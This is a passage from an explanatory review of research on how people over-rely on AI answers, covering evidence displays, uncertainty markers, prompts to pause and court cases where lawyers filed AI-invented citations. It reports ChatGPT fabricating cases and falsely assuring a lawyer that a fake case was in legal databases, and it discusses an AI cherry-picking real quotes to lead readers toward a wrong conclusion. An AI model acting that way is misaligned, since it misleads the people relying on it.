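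Much of the improvement came from pooling several people's judgments. Individuals with evidence were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences in this round, but their majority vote was right on 84.5%. A company that pays several people to rate each sentence can use the majority vote, but someone checking a chatbot's answer on their own has only the evidence.

The 91.3% may also overstate the benefit of evidence. The 89.3% came from the first round of ratings, but to collect enough ratings, the researchers ran another round and let earlier participants return, so many raters had already practised the task. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it would on new material.

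### Practised raters gained nothing from the evidence

A final round tested how much practice mattered, with about 471 people in each of four groups. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than newer raters had been with evidence.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The full display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their score on the difficult sentences to 70.0%. The table shows the effect on overall accuracy when the AI handled the other 1,638 sentences.

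| Who decided the 280 difficult sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first round | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, later round | 91.3% |
| Unaided people, final round | 90.3% |
| People with evidence, final round | 90.5% |
| People with the full display, final round | 88.9% |

Within the final round, evidence added only 0.2 points. Comparisons between rounds are rougher, partly because each sentence had fewer ratings in the final round, making the majority vote less reliable.

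One explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotes added little. Another is that the better raters were more likely to come back. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and some participants had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

Most chatbot users have never practised fact-checking, so the results of the earlier rounds probably apply better to them. For professional checkers, the final round suggests that an assistant that shows only evidence may help little, while one that also gives its verdicts could do harm.

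### A whole article, three passages or an explanation

Raters in the DeepMind experiments could search the web for evidence beyond what the AI had picked. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, removed that option and compared showing people selected passages with showing them a complete source.

The 162 participants checked details that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, the AI had filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding. Its original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and replaced about 30% of the answers with them. For example, the study in an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, took place in Scotland, but the wrong answer gave its location as Alberta, Canada.

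One group of 54 could open the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI's explanation. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
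| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people made very different kinds of mistake depending on what they read. People who read explanations rejected hardly any right answers, but they accepted three times as many wrong ones as people who read passages. The passages cut the time people took by more than a quarter without increasing overreliance, but they made people reject more right answers.

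The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location. On answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to the animal, people with the whole article were the most accurate, though their lead over the passages group wasn't statistically significant. Three paragraphs may not cover every point in such an answer, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm.

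The 60% figure probably overstates the danger of explanations in general. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes pointed out the mistake anyway. Participants therefore trusted its explanations as independent checks. An AI that actually looked for mistakes would have defended fewer of the wrong answers.

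The study also can't show how many people would look at the evidence, because the researchers excluded data from participants who hadn't opened enough of it and replaced those who repeatedly failed to.

### When a verdict does more good than harm

In all three experiments, the AI's verdict or explanation helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so whether it is worth showing depends on how often the AI is right. The table compares people who saw a verdict or explanation with people who saw only passages or quotes, and gives the AI accuracy at which the two groups would decide correctly equally often.

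| Experiment | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when the AI is wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Jain and colleagues, second round | 7 points | 19 points | 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | 14 points | 40 points | 74% |

These rough estimates come from fairly small groups and assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI. Still, they suggest that withholding the verdict helps mainly when the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The AI was wrong that often on the 280 difficult sentences, but not on the full set of 1,918.

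Above the break-even point, though, a person may add nothing. At the rates in the first two experiments, someone who copied the AI's verdicts would be right more often than someone who weighed them once the AI's accuracy passed about 73% to 76%. This leaves a very narrow range in which it is best to show people the verdict and let them decide. It supports letting the AI decide where it is reliable and giving people evidence without a verdict where it isn't. In the third experiment the range was much wider, and explanations would remain the best option until about 95% of the AI's answers were right.

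The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, passages in the third experiment would be better than explanations unless the AI was right more than 93% of the time. A researcher compiling data on drug doses might accept rejecting more right answers in order to catch more wrong ones, but someone looking up a film's release date probably wouldn't.

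### When the evidence is one click away

Evidence can help only if people look at it, and most participants in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did. The 208 online participants assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation, which either justified the verdict or described what made the AI more or less certain.

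| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened either document. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants opened a link for about a quarter of the answers that had one.

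The task's design explains much of this. The documents were in boxes on the same screen as the claim, so participants could reveal the text with one click, without loading a web page or searching it for the relevant part. They also had little else to do. After each claim, the researchers asked participants what they had based their decision on. "Evidence" was one of the options, which would have reminded them to look at it next time.

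The group without explanations opened the most documents, so explanations seem to have partly replaced the evidence, probably because they summarised it. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations may also have encouraged people to open the documents by referring to them, but this can't be the main reason people opened them. People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less.

Nobody has shown how much of the difference from the earlier experiment is due to the single click, because the two studies also differed in their questions, instructions and participants. A direct test would use the same passages and randomly assign whether they appear in a box on the screen or on an external page.

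The researchers changed the task after watching people try an early version. At first, participants had to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people judged the AI, so they set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research". The early sessions involved only three people, but they suggest that some people will check a claim themselves when given short, relevant evidence.

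Participants followed 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, which is low compared with other studies. But the new choice let them avoid a wrong verdict by asking for more research, without deciding what was true. When the verdict was right, they still asked for more research about 27% of the time.

Explanations didn't significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, because everyone in this study saw the verdict, and the groups differed only in what came with it. Every group also had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. A later version of the paper, reprinted in Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports that people relied less on the AI when they used the evidence. But people chose when to use it, and may have been more likely to do so when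 they already doubted the verdict.

### Does it work on other tasks?

Checking sentences against the web may suit people unusually well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project, also led by Jain, that tried to divide the work between people and an AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on a wide range of tasks. More than 420 people answered questions from a set of 1,886, which included factual questions, graduate-level science, long reading passages and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone.

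The AI alone answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, and the best division of work between people and the AI reached 69.3%. That is about four more correct answers, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

The AI was much more accurate than the participants, whose majority vote was right only 49.9% of the time. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect division of questions between people and the AI could have added only about nine points. The researchers couldn't tell which questions those were, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence was uninformative. The fact-checking model's confidence had been a much better guide to whether its answers were right, and the success of the DeepMind method depended on that.

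The researchers also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which the AI was least confident. These people's accuracy was 17.4 points higher than unaided people's when the AI's main answer was right, and 5.3 points higher when it was wrong, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. People tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

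Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but it is weaker evidence than the DeepMind result. For that result, Jain and colleagues counted a display as causing overreliance if people did worse with it than without it. Here people did no worse with the help, which was just much more useful when the AI was right.

None of the groups saw evidence without the AI's answers, so we can't tell from the project whether evidence alone helps on other tasks. Its results are still a reason not to expect gains like those in the DeepMind experiments wherever people and an AI share the work. It is also unclear what would count as evidence for some tasks. A quote can show how much vitamin C is in a strawberry, but a graduate-level physics problem may need a calculation that no source contains.

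### Who chooses the evidence?

The AI can still influence readers when its verdict is hidden, because it may choose the searches, pages and quotes. If it has reached the wrong conclusion, it may select evidence that leads the reader to the same one, even while quoting every source accurately.

For example, one claim in the experiment by Warren and colleagues was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as was used to build it. The claim came from a meme that quoted a real text. The text does say that a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but it adds that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A reader who saw only the first part would have a real quote in support of a false claim.

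Readers may also judge such evidence by unreliable cues. When Warren and colleagues removed source names, some participants considered passages with statistics more credible, even though they did not know where the numbers came from. The researchers warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

To detect whether the selection of evidence misleads people, a study has to compare what they conclude from the selected evidence with what they conclude from a fuller or more balanced set. The experiments differ in how far they allow this comparison.

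| Experiment | Who or what chose the evidence | Could it detect misleading selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Software that matched passages to the answer, right or wrong | Partly, because another group had the whole article |
| Si and colleagues | Software that matched Wikipedia passages to the claim | Partly, because the researchers knew which passages were needed |
| Jain and colleagues | The AI fact-checker | Only on average, by comparing search results with and without selected quotes |
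| Warren and colleagues | The researchers, who gave every group the same documents | No |

The experiment with the news articles comes closest to a direct test. The software searched for passages that resembled the answer, even when the answer was wrong, so it could have picked text that seemed to confirm the mistake. Yet people shown the passages accepted no more wrong answers than people shown the whole article. This is reassuring, but the software only matched words, without judging which answer was right, and the planted errors contradicted the articles. An AI that selects quotes to support its own conclusion could be more misleading.

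For the 2023 experiment, the researchers recorded whether the ten passages contained every sentence needed to judge the claim. The passages contained all of these sentences for 81.5% of the claims and at least one for 93%. Researchers can therefore compare people's accuracy on claims with complete and incomplete evidence. This would show the effect of missing evidence, but not the effect of a one-sided selection of passages from a larger set.

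The DeepMind experiments offer some evidence that the AI's selection helped on average. People who saw quotes as well as search results were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for those who saw only the search results, though this difference could be due to chance. The selection may still have misled people in some cases. Jain and colleagues sorted their results by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was good, and they acknowledge that the AI may sometimes have drawn the wrong conclusion from sound evidence. The 64.0% accuracy on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong therefore doesn't show that people can resist bad evidence. Raters could also see the rest of the search results and run their own searches, which would have protected them from a poor selection.

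A stronger test would use false claims that have real quotes both for and against them. Some participants would see a balanced selection, and others only the quotes that make the claim look true. If the second group accepted many more false claims, hiding the verdict would be a weak safeguard against an AI that had already reached the wrong conclusion. None of these experiments included that comparison, though the one-sided links in Kim and colleagues' experiment resemble what the second group would see.

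## Marking doubtful claims and prompting people to check

Evidence beside an answer helps only if people look at it, and many look at very little of it. Designers have tried marking the claims most likely to be wrong, so that readers with little time know which ones to check. They have also tried making people pause and think before they can accept an answer.

### What a marker could save

Suppose an AI writes a report with 100 claims, 8 of them wrong. Software marks 10 claims as doubtful, and 6 of those are wrong, so it raises 4 false alarms and misses 2 errors. For the table, also suppose that a check takes 30 seconds and always gives the right result.

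| What the reader does | Time spent checking | Wrong claims accepted (of 8) | Right claims rejected (of 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | None | 8 | 0 |
| Checks ten claims at random | 5 minutes | About 7 | 0 |
| Checks the ten marked claims | 5 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| Rejects the ten marked claims without checking | None | 2 | 4 |
| Checks everything | 50 minutes | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the marked claims takes a tenth of the time and catches three-quarters of the errors. A reader who picked claims at random would have to check 75 to catch as many errors.

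Whether the marker reduces overreliance depends on what the reader did before. A reader who used to accept everything now accepts six fewer errors. But one who used to check everything and now trusts unmarked text saves 45 minutes and accepts two errors they would have caught.

Trusting the unmarked claims can still be sensible. Two of the 90 are wrong, or about 2.2%, and in the earlier cost-benefit example, checking wasn't worthwhile when fewer than 2.5% of answers were wrong. But that example assumed an error cost $10. If an error costs $100, the reader should check the unmarked claims too. Readers rarely know how many errors a marker misses, so they usually can't work out whether checking is worthwhile.

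### Three ways to show uncertainty

Software can mark doubtful claims using the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word as it writes. These probabilities are an imperfect guide to truth. A word may have a low probability only because a synonym would have worked just as well, as with "big" and "large", and a common misconception may have a high probability. Software can also prompt the model to estimate its own uncertainty as a percentage.

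*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether such information leads people to check more. The 192 participants, mostly American graduates without medical jobs, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. Each question came with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links under each answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

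Four groups of 48 saw the same answers with different displays.

| Display | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| None | The answer and its links |
| Whole answer | One uncertainty percentage, with a red bar |
| Words | Red shading on individual words, darker where the model's probability was lower |
| Relations between claims | A diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage |

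The next table shows how often each group checked and what they decided.

| | None | Whole answer | Words | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 56% | No clear change | No clear change | 32% |
| Searched the web | 34% | No clear change | No clear change | 25% |
| Right answers accepted | 83% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 52% | 55% | 57% | 52% |
| Correct decisions | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

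None of the displays led people to check more or decide better. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of all answers, compared with 67% without a display), and the diagram made them check less.

The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain. The paper reports an overall click rate of 32% for the diagram group, but its separate analysis gives 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average 32%. The figures for web searches are consistent.

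### Why the diagram reduced checking

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a substitute for an outside check. Because they could inspect the arguments and their percentages, they may have felt that they had already tested the answer. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information". Similarly, Warren and colleagues found that people who got explanations opened fewer evidence documents. The diagram in the Villavicencio study showed both the AI's reasoning and its uncertainty, so the study can't show which of the two discouraged checking.

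Less checking didn't clearly do harm, though. People with the diagram searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers, the same as the overall rate without a display, but for only 16% of the right ones. They seem to have mainly skipped searches that would have confirmed a right answer. They also accepted wrong answers as often as people without a display did.

The checks weren't very effective. Without any display, participants opened a link for more than half of the answers and still accepted 52% of the wrong ones. The questions were difficult, and some links were broken or irrelevant. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

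The researchers also suggest that the displays didn't improve decisions because language models tend to understate their uncertainty. This doesn't fit the whole-answer display very well. Its uncertainty percentages for the four wrong answers were 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%, while three of the right answers had 7%, 21% and 52%. On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty above 50%, taken literally, means that the opposite answer is more likely. Anyone who followed that rule would have rejected three of the four wrong answers, but participants who saw these percentages rejected only 45% of the wrong answers.

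Perhaps they didn't know what to do with the number. Some complained that they couldn't tell how the AI had arrived at it, and others treated it as a general signal to be careful. One wrote, "At around 50%, I had to really dig."

These results should be treated with some caution. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on about ten measures. Six of the roughly 30 comparisons were statistically significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. The displays also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so those differences, rather than the level of detail, may explain the results.

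### When the colours pointed to the error

Colour-coding worked much better in a study of car buying. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between pairs of SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool that gave no sources. Four of the five questions were routine. For the last, the AI tended to give a misleading figure, one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task required the space with the seats folded down.

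In the second experiment, 120 people all used an AI tool, and some saw its measurements in colour. Red meant that the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and green meant a higher probability. The table shows how often people chose the right car.

| | Routine questions | Misleading question |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, ordinary search | 92% | 93% |
| First experiment, AI search | 95% | 47% |
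| Second experiment, no colours | High | 26% |
| Second experiment, red and green | High, no clear difference | 58% |
| Second experiment, red only | High, no clear difference | 53% |

On routine questions, the AI tool was as good as ordinary search and took about half the time. On the misleading question, 27 of the 51 people with the AI tool got a wrong answer from it, and all 27 accepted it. The other 24 happened to word their queries in a way that produced the right answer, which they also accepted. The 47% who answered correctly therefore did so because the tool was right, not because they caught a mistake. Afterwards, people rated the AI tool and the search engine as equally reliable.

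The colours roughly doubled the share of right choices on the misleading question, mainly because people ran another query to check the red numbers. The next table covers people who asked the AI for the whole comparison in their first query.

| Asked a useful follow-up question | Without colours | With colours |
|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 2 of 19 | 5 of 24 |
| Misleading question | 2 of 19 | 15 of 31 |

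So the colours increased checking mostly where it was needed, but about half of the people who saw them still didn't follow up. In the example with 100 claims, readers who checked only half of the marked claims would catch about three of the eight errors and accept the other five.

The experiment also made the marks unusually helpful. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the misleading question, so the error tended to appear in red and asking again usually corrected it. A real tool might repeat the mistake or show a wrong number in green. The study shows that people can respond to a good warning, but it included only one misleading question and did not measure how often real tools give good warnings.

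Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the numbers, which decided the question, and participants could check them with one more query. In the medical study, the shading could fall on any word in two paragraphs, and some participants called it "visual noise". Checking a doubtful word meant finding and understanding a medical source. These differences may explain why the colours helped and the shading didn't.

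Screen layout can also direct attention. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI summary into claims and links each one to evidence that supports or contradicts it. One version places the documents with the strongest evidence closest to the summary. In a user study, people were more accurate and found the work less demanding with this layout than with a plain list, especially when they had to find relevant documents. The list had the same links between claims and evidence, so the benefit came from the layout and not from marking suspect claims.

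### Making people pause

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people to make them think. It doesn't require the software to know which claims are doubtful. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it in 2021 on decisions about nutrition and reported that it can reduce overreliance. It has three common forms.

| Form | What the person has to do | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Give their own answer before seeing the AI's | They notice when the AI disagrees with them |
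| Wait | Think about the question until the AI's answer appears | They have time to form a view |
| Ask for the advice | Request the AI's answer if they want it | They may decide that they don't need it |

A forced pause delays people just as long when the AI is right as when it is wrong. A ten-second wait before each of 100 answers adds almost 17 minutes, even if only eight of the answers are wrong. A pause also gives people no new information. Someone who doesn't know whether a drug has official approval won't find out by thinking for longer.

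One way around this is to give people something to read during the pause. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the AI's answer. Six people with food-science experience tried it. They inspected the evidence before revealing the answer, and traced some problems to the system's choice of search terms or data. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the delay reduced overreliance. The study also revealed a limit of any such design, which is that if the evidence omits a fact the user doesn't know, nothing on the screen will show that it's missing.

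### Three prompts compared

The experiment by Bo and colleagues on logic problems and jars of beans, described in the first section, compared a general reminder, highlighted words and a form of cognitive forcing. The cognitive forcing hid the AI's final answer, so people had to work it out from the AI's reasoning. The 400 participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. The advice was bad about as often as it was good.

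The table compares each group with a control group that got the plain advice.

| | Logic problems | Jar estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Less overreliance and less underreliance | No clear improvement in appropriate reliance |
| Highlighted words | Less overreliance, but possibly more underreliance | People were less willing to adopt good advice in full |
| Hidden answer | Less overreliance, but possibly more underreliance | Less overreliance, but more underreliance on one measure |

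Highlighting and hiding the answer mostly made people rely on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. None of the three prompts significantly changed how many final answers were right.

Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic problems right alone and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always used the correct answer when either they or the AI had it, so bad decisions about when to rely on the AI lowered their score by 16 percentage points.

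Participants' confidence was a poor guide to when they should check. In some conditions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice. Participants also took significantly longer when the answer was hidden, and highlighting made them view the advice less favourably.

Everyone in this experiment, including the control group, answered before seeing the advice. Answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the study tested whether other prompts added anything to it. Bo and colleagues chose this design to get participants to engage with the questions, and they warn that showing the advice straight away can make overreliance look artificially high. But many chatbot users do see the answer straight away, so experiments that ask participants to answer first may underestimate how often people accept wrong answers in everyday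 use.

### General warnings and specific ones

The reminder's success on the logic problems is surprising, because it was the same under every answer and so didn't show which ones were wrong. It presumably made people examine all of the advice more closely. That can help with a logic problem, because everything needed to solve it is on the page, but it might help less with a factual claim that the reader would have to look up.

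The effect may also wear off. Participants saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are right, 19 out of 20 reminders will be unnecessary.

However, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

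More specific warnings look more promising. The review cites a study by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. For instance, a car buyer warned that a chatbot often confuses cargo space with the seats up and cargo space with the seats down would know which number to check. But someone has to discover the pattern of mistakes first, and few studies have tested this approach.

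Blanchard and colleagues also separate three steps that researchers often treat as one: doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. A prompt can succeed at one step and fail at the next. PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the AI without clearly changing how much they edited its text, and many participants in the medical study checked wrong answers and accepted them anyway. The car buyers did better because the red numbers gave them something specific to doubt, and they could resolve that doubt with a second query.

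## Lawyers who filed AI-invented case citations without checking them

People don't always check claims, even when checking is easy. Courts have recorded hundreds of cases in which lawyers relied on material that an AI had made up, though a case citation takes only minutes to check. A citation has a short, fixed format. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, which publishes decisions of US appeals courts. Anyone can enter it on a free website and see which case is there. Lawyers also have a professional duty to check what they file, and their opponents have good reason to look for mistakes.

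### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Judge P. Kevin Castel describes what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT made the argument without citing any cases. When he asked for "specific holdings" and then for "more cases", it invented them.

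One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited as 925 F.3d 1339. Schwartz had only an excerpt. He looked for the full decision, couldn't find it, and cited it anyway. His testimony doesn't make clear whether he searched before the first filing on March 1 or before a second one in April.

Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but didn't look at any of the cases.

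Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they had found didn't support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded this to Schwartz without reading it. The judge couldn't find several of the cases either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz put together excerpts, and LoDuca swore to them. The judge called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* excerpt "gibberish". The excerpt begins with a claim about one man's death and then becomes a claim by another man who missed a flight because of overbooking.

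Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main American legal databases. In May, Schwartz gave the court screenshots of this exchange and suggested that ChatGPT had misled him before he filed. In June, he stated that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions on May 4, long after the filing, when he already suspected that the case was fake.

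The judge found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges named as authors of the fake decisions. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, and wrote that the record would look quite different if these two had admitted the problem early.

Schwartz therefore did try the easy check on at least one case, and it gave the correct result. The check didn't help because he explained the result away: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." But the citation was to a published volume, and the page it gave falls within a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

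### The English cases

In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025).

In the first case, Frederick Ayinde challenged a council's failure to house him while it reviewed his application. His lawyers cited five fake authorities. Regan (2025) notes in *The insider* that there is no accepted explanation of where they came from. According to Mondaq, his barrister told the court that she might have searched on Google or Safari and drawn on AI summaries of the results. If so, she may have used AI without realising it. The barrister and the law centre that instructed her each had to pay the council £2,000.

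The same filing misstated a real law. It claimed that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the Act uses the word "may." Catching this mistake would have required reading the section, not just confirming that it exists.

The second case was an £89.4 million claim by Hamad Al-Haroun against Qatar National Bank. The law firm Bristows reports that his side's witness statements cited 45 authorities, of which 18 didn't exist. Many of the others didn't contain the words quoted from them or didn't support the argument. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it.

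According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the court referred the solicitor to his regulator but didn't start contempt proceedings in either case. A lawyer is in contempt only if they know the material is false or don't honestly believe it is true, so carelessness isn't enough.

### Asking the AI to fix its own mistakes

By 2026, lawyers had heard many warnings about invented citations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a lawyer used Anthropic's Claude to write a motion. A law clerk noticed fabricated quotes in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it.

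Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotes that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, though he also granted part of the motion.

This lawyer had a specific reason to doubt the text and could have checked the quotes quickly. Instead, he asked the system that had made the mistakes to check the quotes.

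### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a public database of such cases. It contained 2,334 cases when Robert interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (November 23, 2026).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It is not meant to cover every fake citation.

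The total includes people who weren't lawyers, and lawyers with no recorded professional sanction. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries on October 12. It found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction.

The count also can't show how often lawyers fail to check citations. Vaquill found 361 entries for American lawyers in 2026 up to that date, which would be 0.36% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings or 0.0036% of ten million. Nobody knows how many such filings lawyers made, or how many fake citations went unnoticed. Filings that lawyers checked and corrected never enter the database.

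The growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. Entries for American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, but the failure rate may not have changed if AI-assisted filings also became about 15 times as common. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The database shows that people sometimes fail to check even when checking is easy and is their professional duty, but it can't show whether such failures are common.

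### Existence and support

Of the four questions a person checking a citation may ask, the two that matter most here are whether the case exists and whether it supports the argument. Checking a quote goes further than the first but not as far as the second.

| Question | What the lawyer has to do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the volume and page | *Varghese*, whose citation leads to another case |
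| Does it contain the quote? | Open the decision and search for the words | Quotes in the Louisiana motion |
| Does it support the argument? | Read the decision and work out what the court decided | *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about lawyers' misconduct, which the fake *Varghese* opinion cites on bankruptcy |

The checks take very different amounts of time. If looking up a case takes two minutes, a lawyer could look up all 45 authorities in the Al-Haroun case in an hour and a half. If reading each one takes 20 minutes, checking whether they support the argument would take 15 hours. Software can do much of the first two checks, and Charlotin has built a tool that looks for invented references, but the third requires legal judgment.

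Checking only that cited cases exist can make a bad filing look sound. Schwartz confirmed that two of ChatGPT's cases were real, but Castel found that almost none of the real authorities in the filing supported the points they were cited for. A real source can also fail this check if its citation is wrong. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI — and it's only getting worse* (2026) describes how a lawyer for Anthropic used Claude to write a citation for a real academic source, and the citation had a false title and false authors.

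Blaze News reports that about 1,500 cases in the database involved fabricated decisions, about 750 misrepresented a decision, and about 500 contained false quotes. Some cases had more than one of these errors. Fabricated decisions are the easiest for an opponent or a judge to prove, so the true share of misrepresented decisions is probably higher.

Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering should invent fewer cases, but they can still misread what they retrieve. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested several such tools. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source didn't support it, so these rates don't measure how often citations fail a support check. The tests date from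 2024 and don't describe current products.

More recent evidence comes from court cases rather than tests. Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 entries for American lawyers that named a product sold to the legal profession. In one, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted in 2026 to using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's data suggest specialised tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. That may be true, but establishing it would require knowing how many filings were prepared with each kind of tool.

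### Why they didn't check

Most of the evidence about why these lawyers didn't check their citations comes from their own explanations to judges who could punish them. Schwartz's changing account of when he questioned ChatGPT shows how unreliable such explanations can be.

In early 2023, lawyers could plausibly say they didn't know that AI could invent cases. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before and testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." The judge didn't believe he was still unaware of the problem by May, after both Avianca and the court had failed to find the cases. Ignorance explains later cases less well. English regulators and professional bodies had published several warnings by January 2024, and the Louisiana lawyer's own clerk had found fabricated quotes. Scientific American reports that an Alabama lawyer who was told he had cited a made-up case promised not to do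 it again, then cited more made-up cases in the next sentence.

Time pressure probably contributes, and The Straits Times reports that it appears in Charlotin's data as an aggravating factor. But Schwartz had asked for and received an extra month to respond to Avianca, and looking up a handful of citations takes minutes. Lack of time better explains not reading every decision in full than not looking up the citations.

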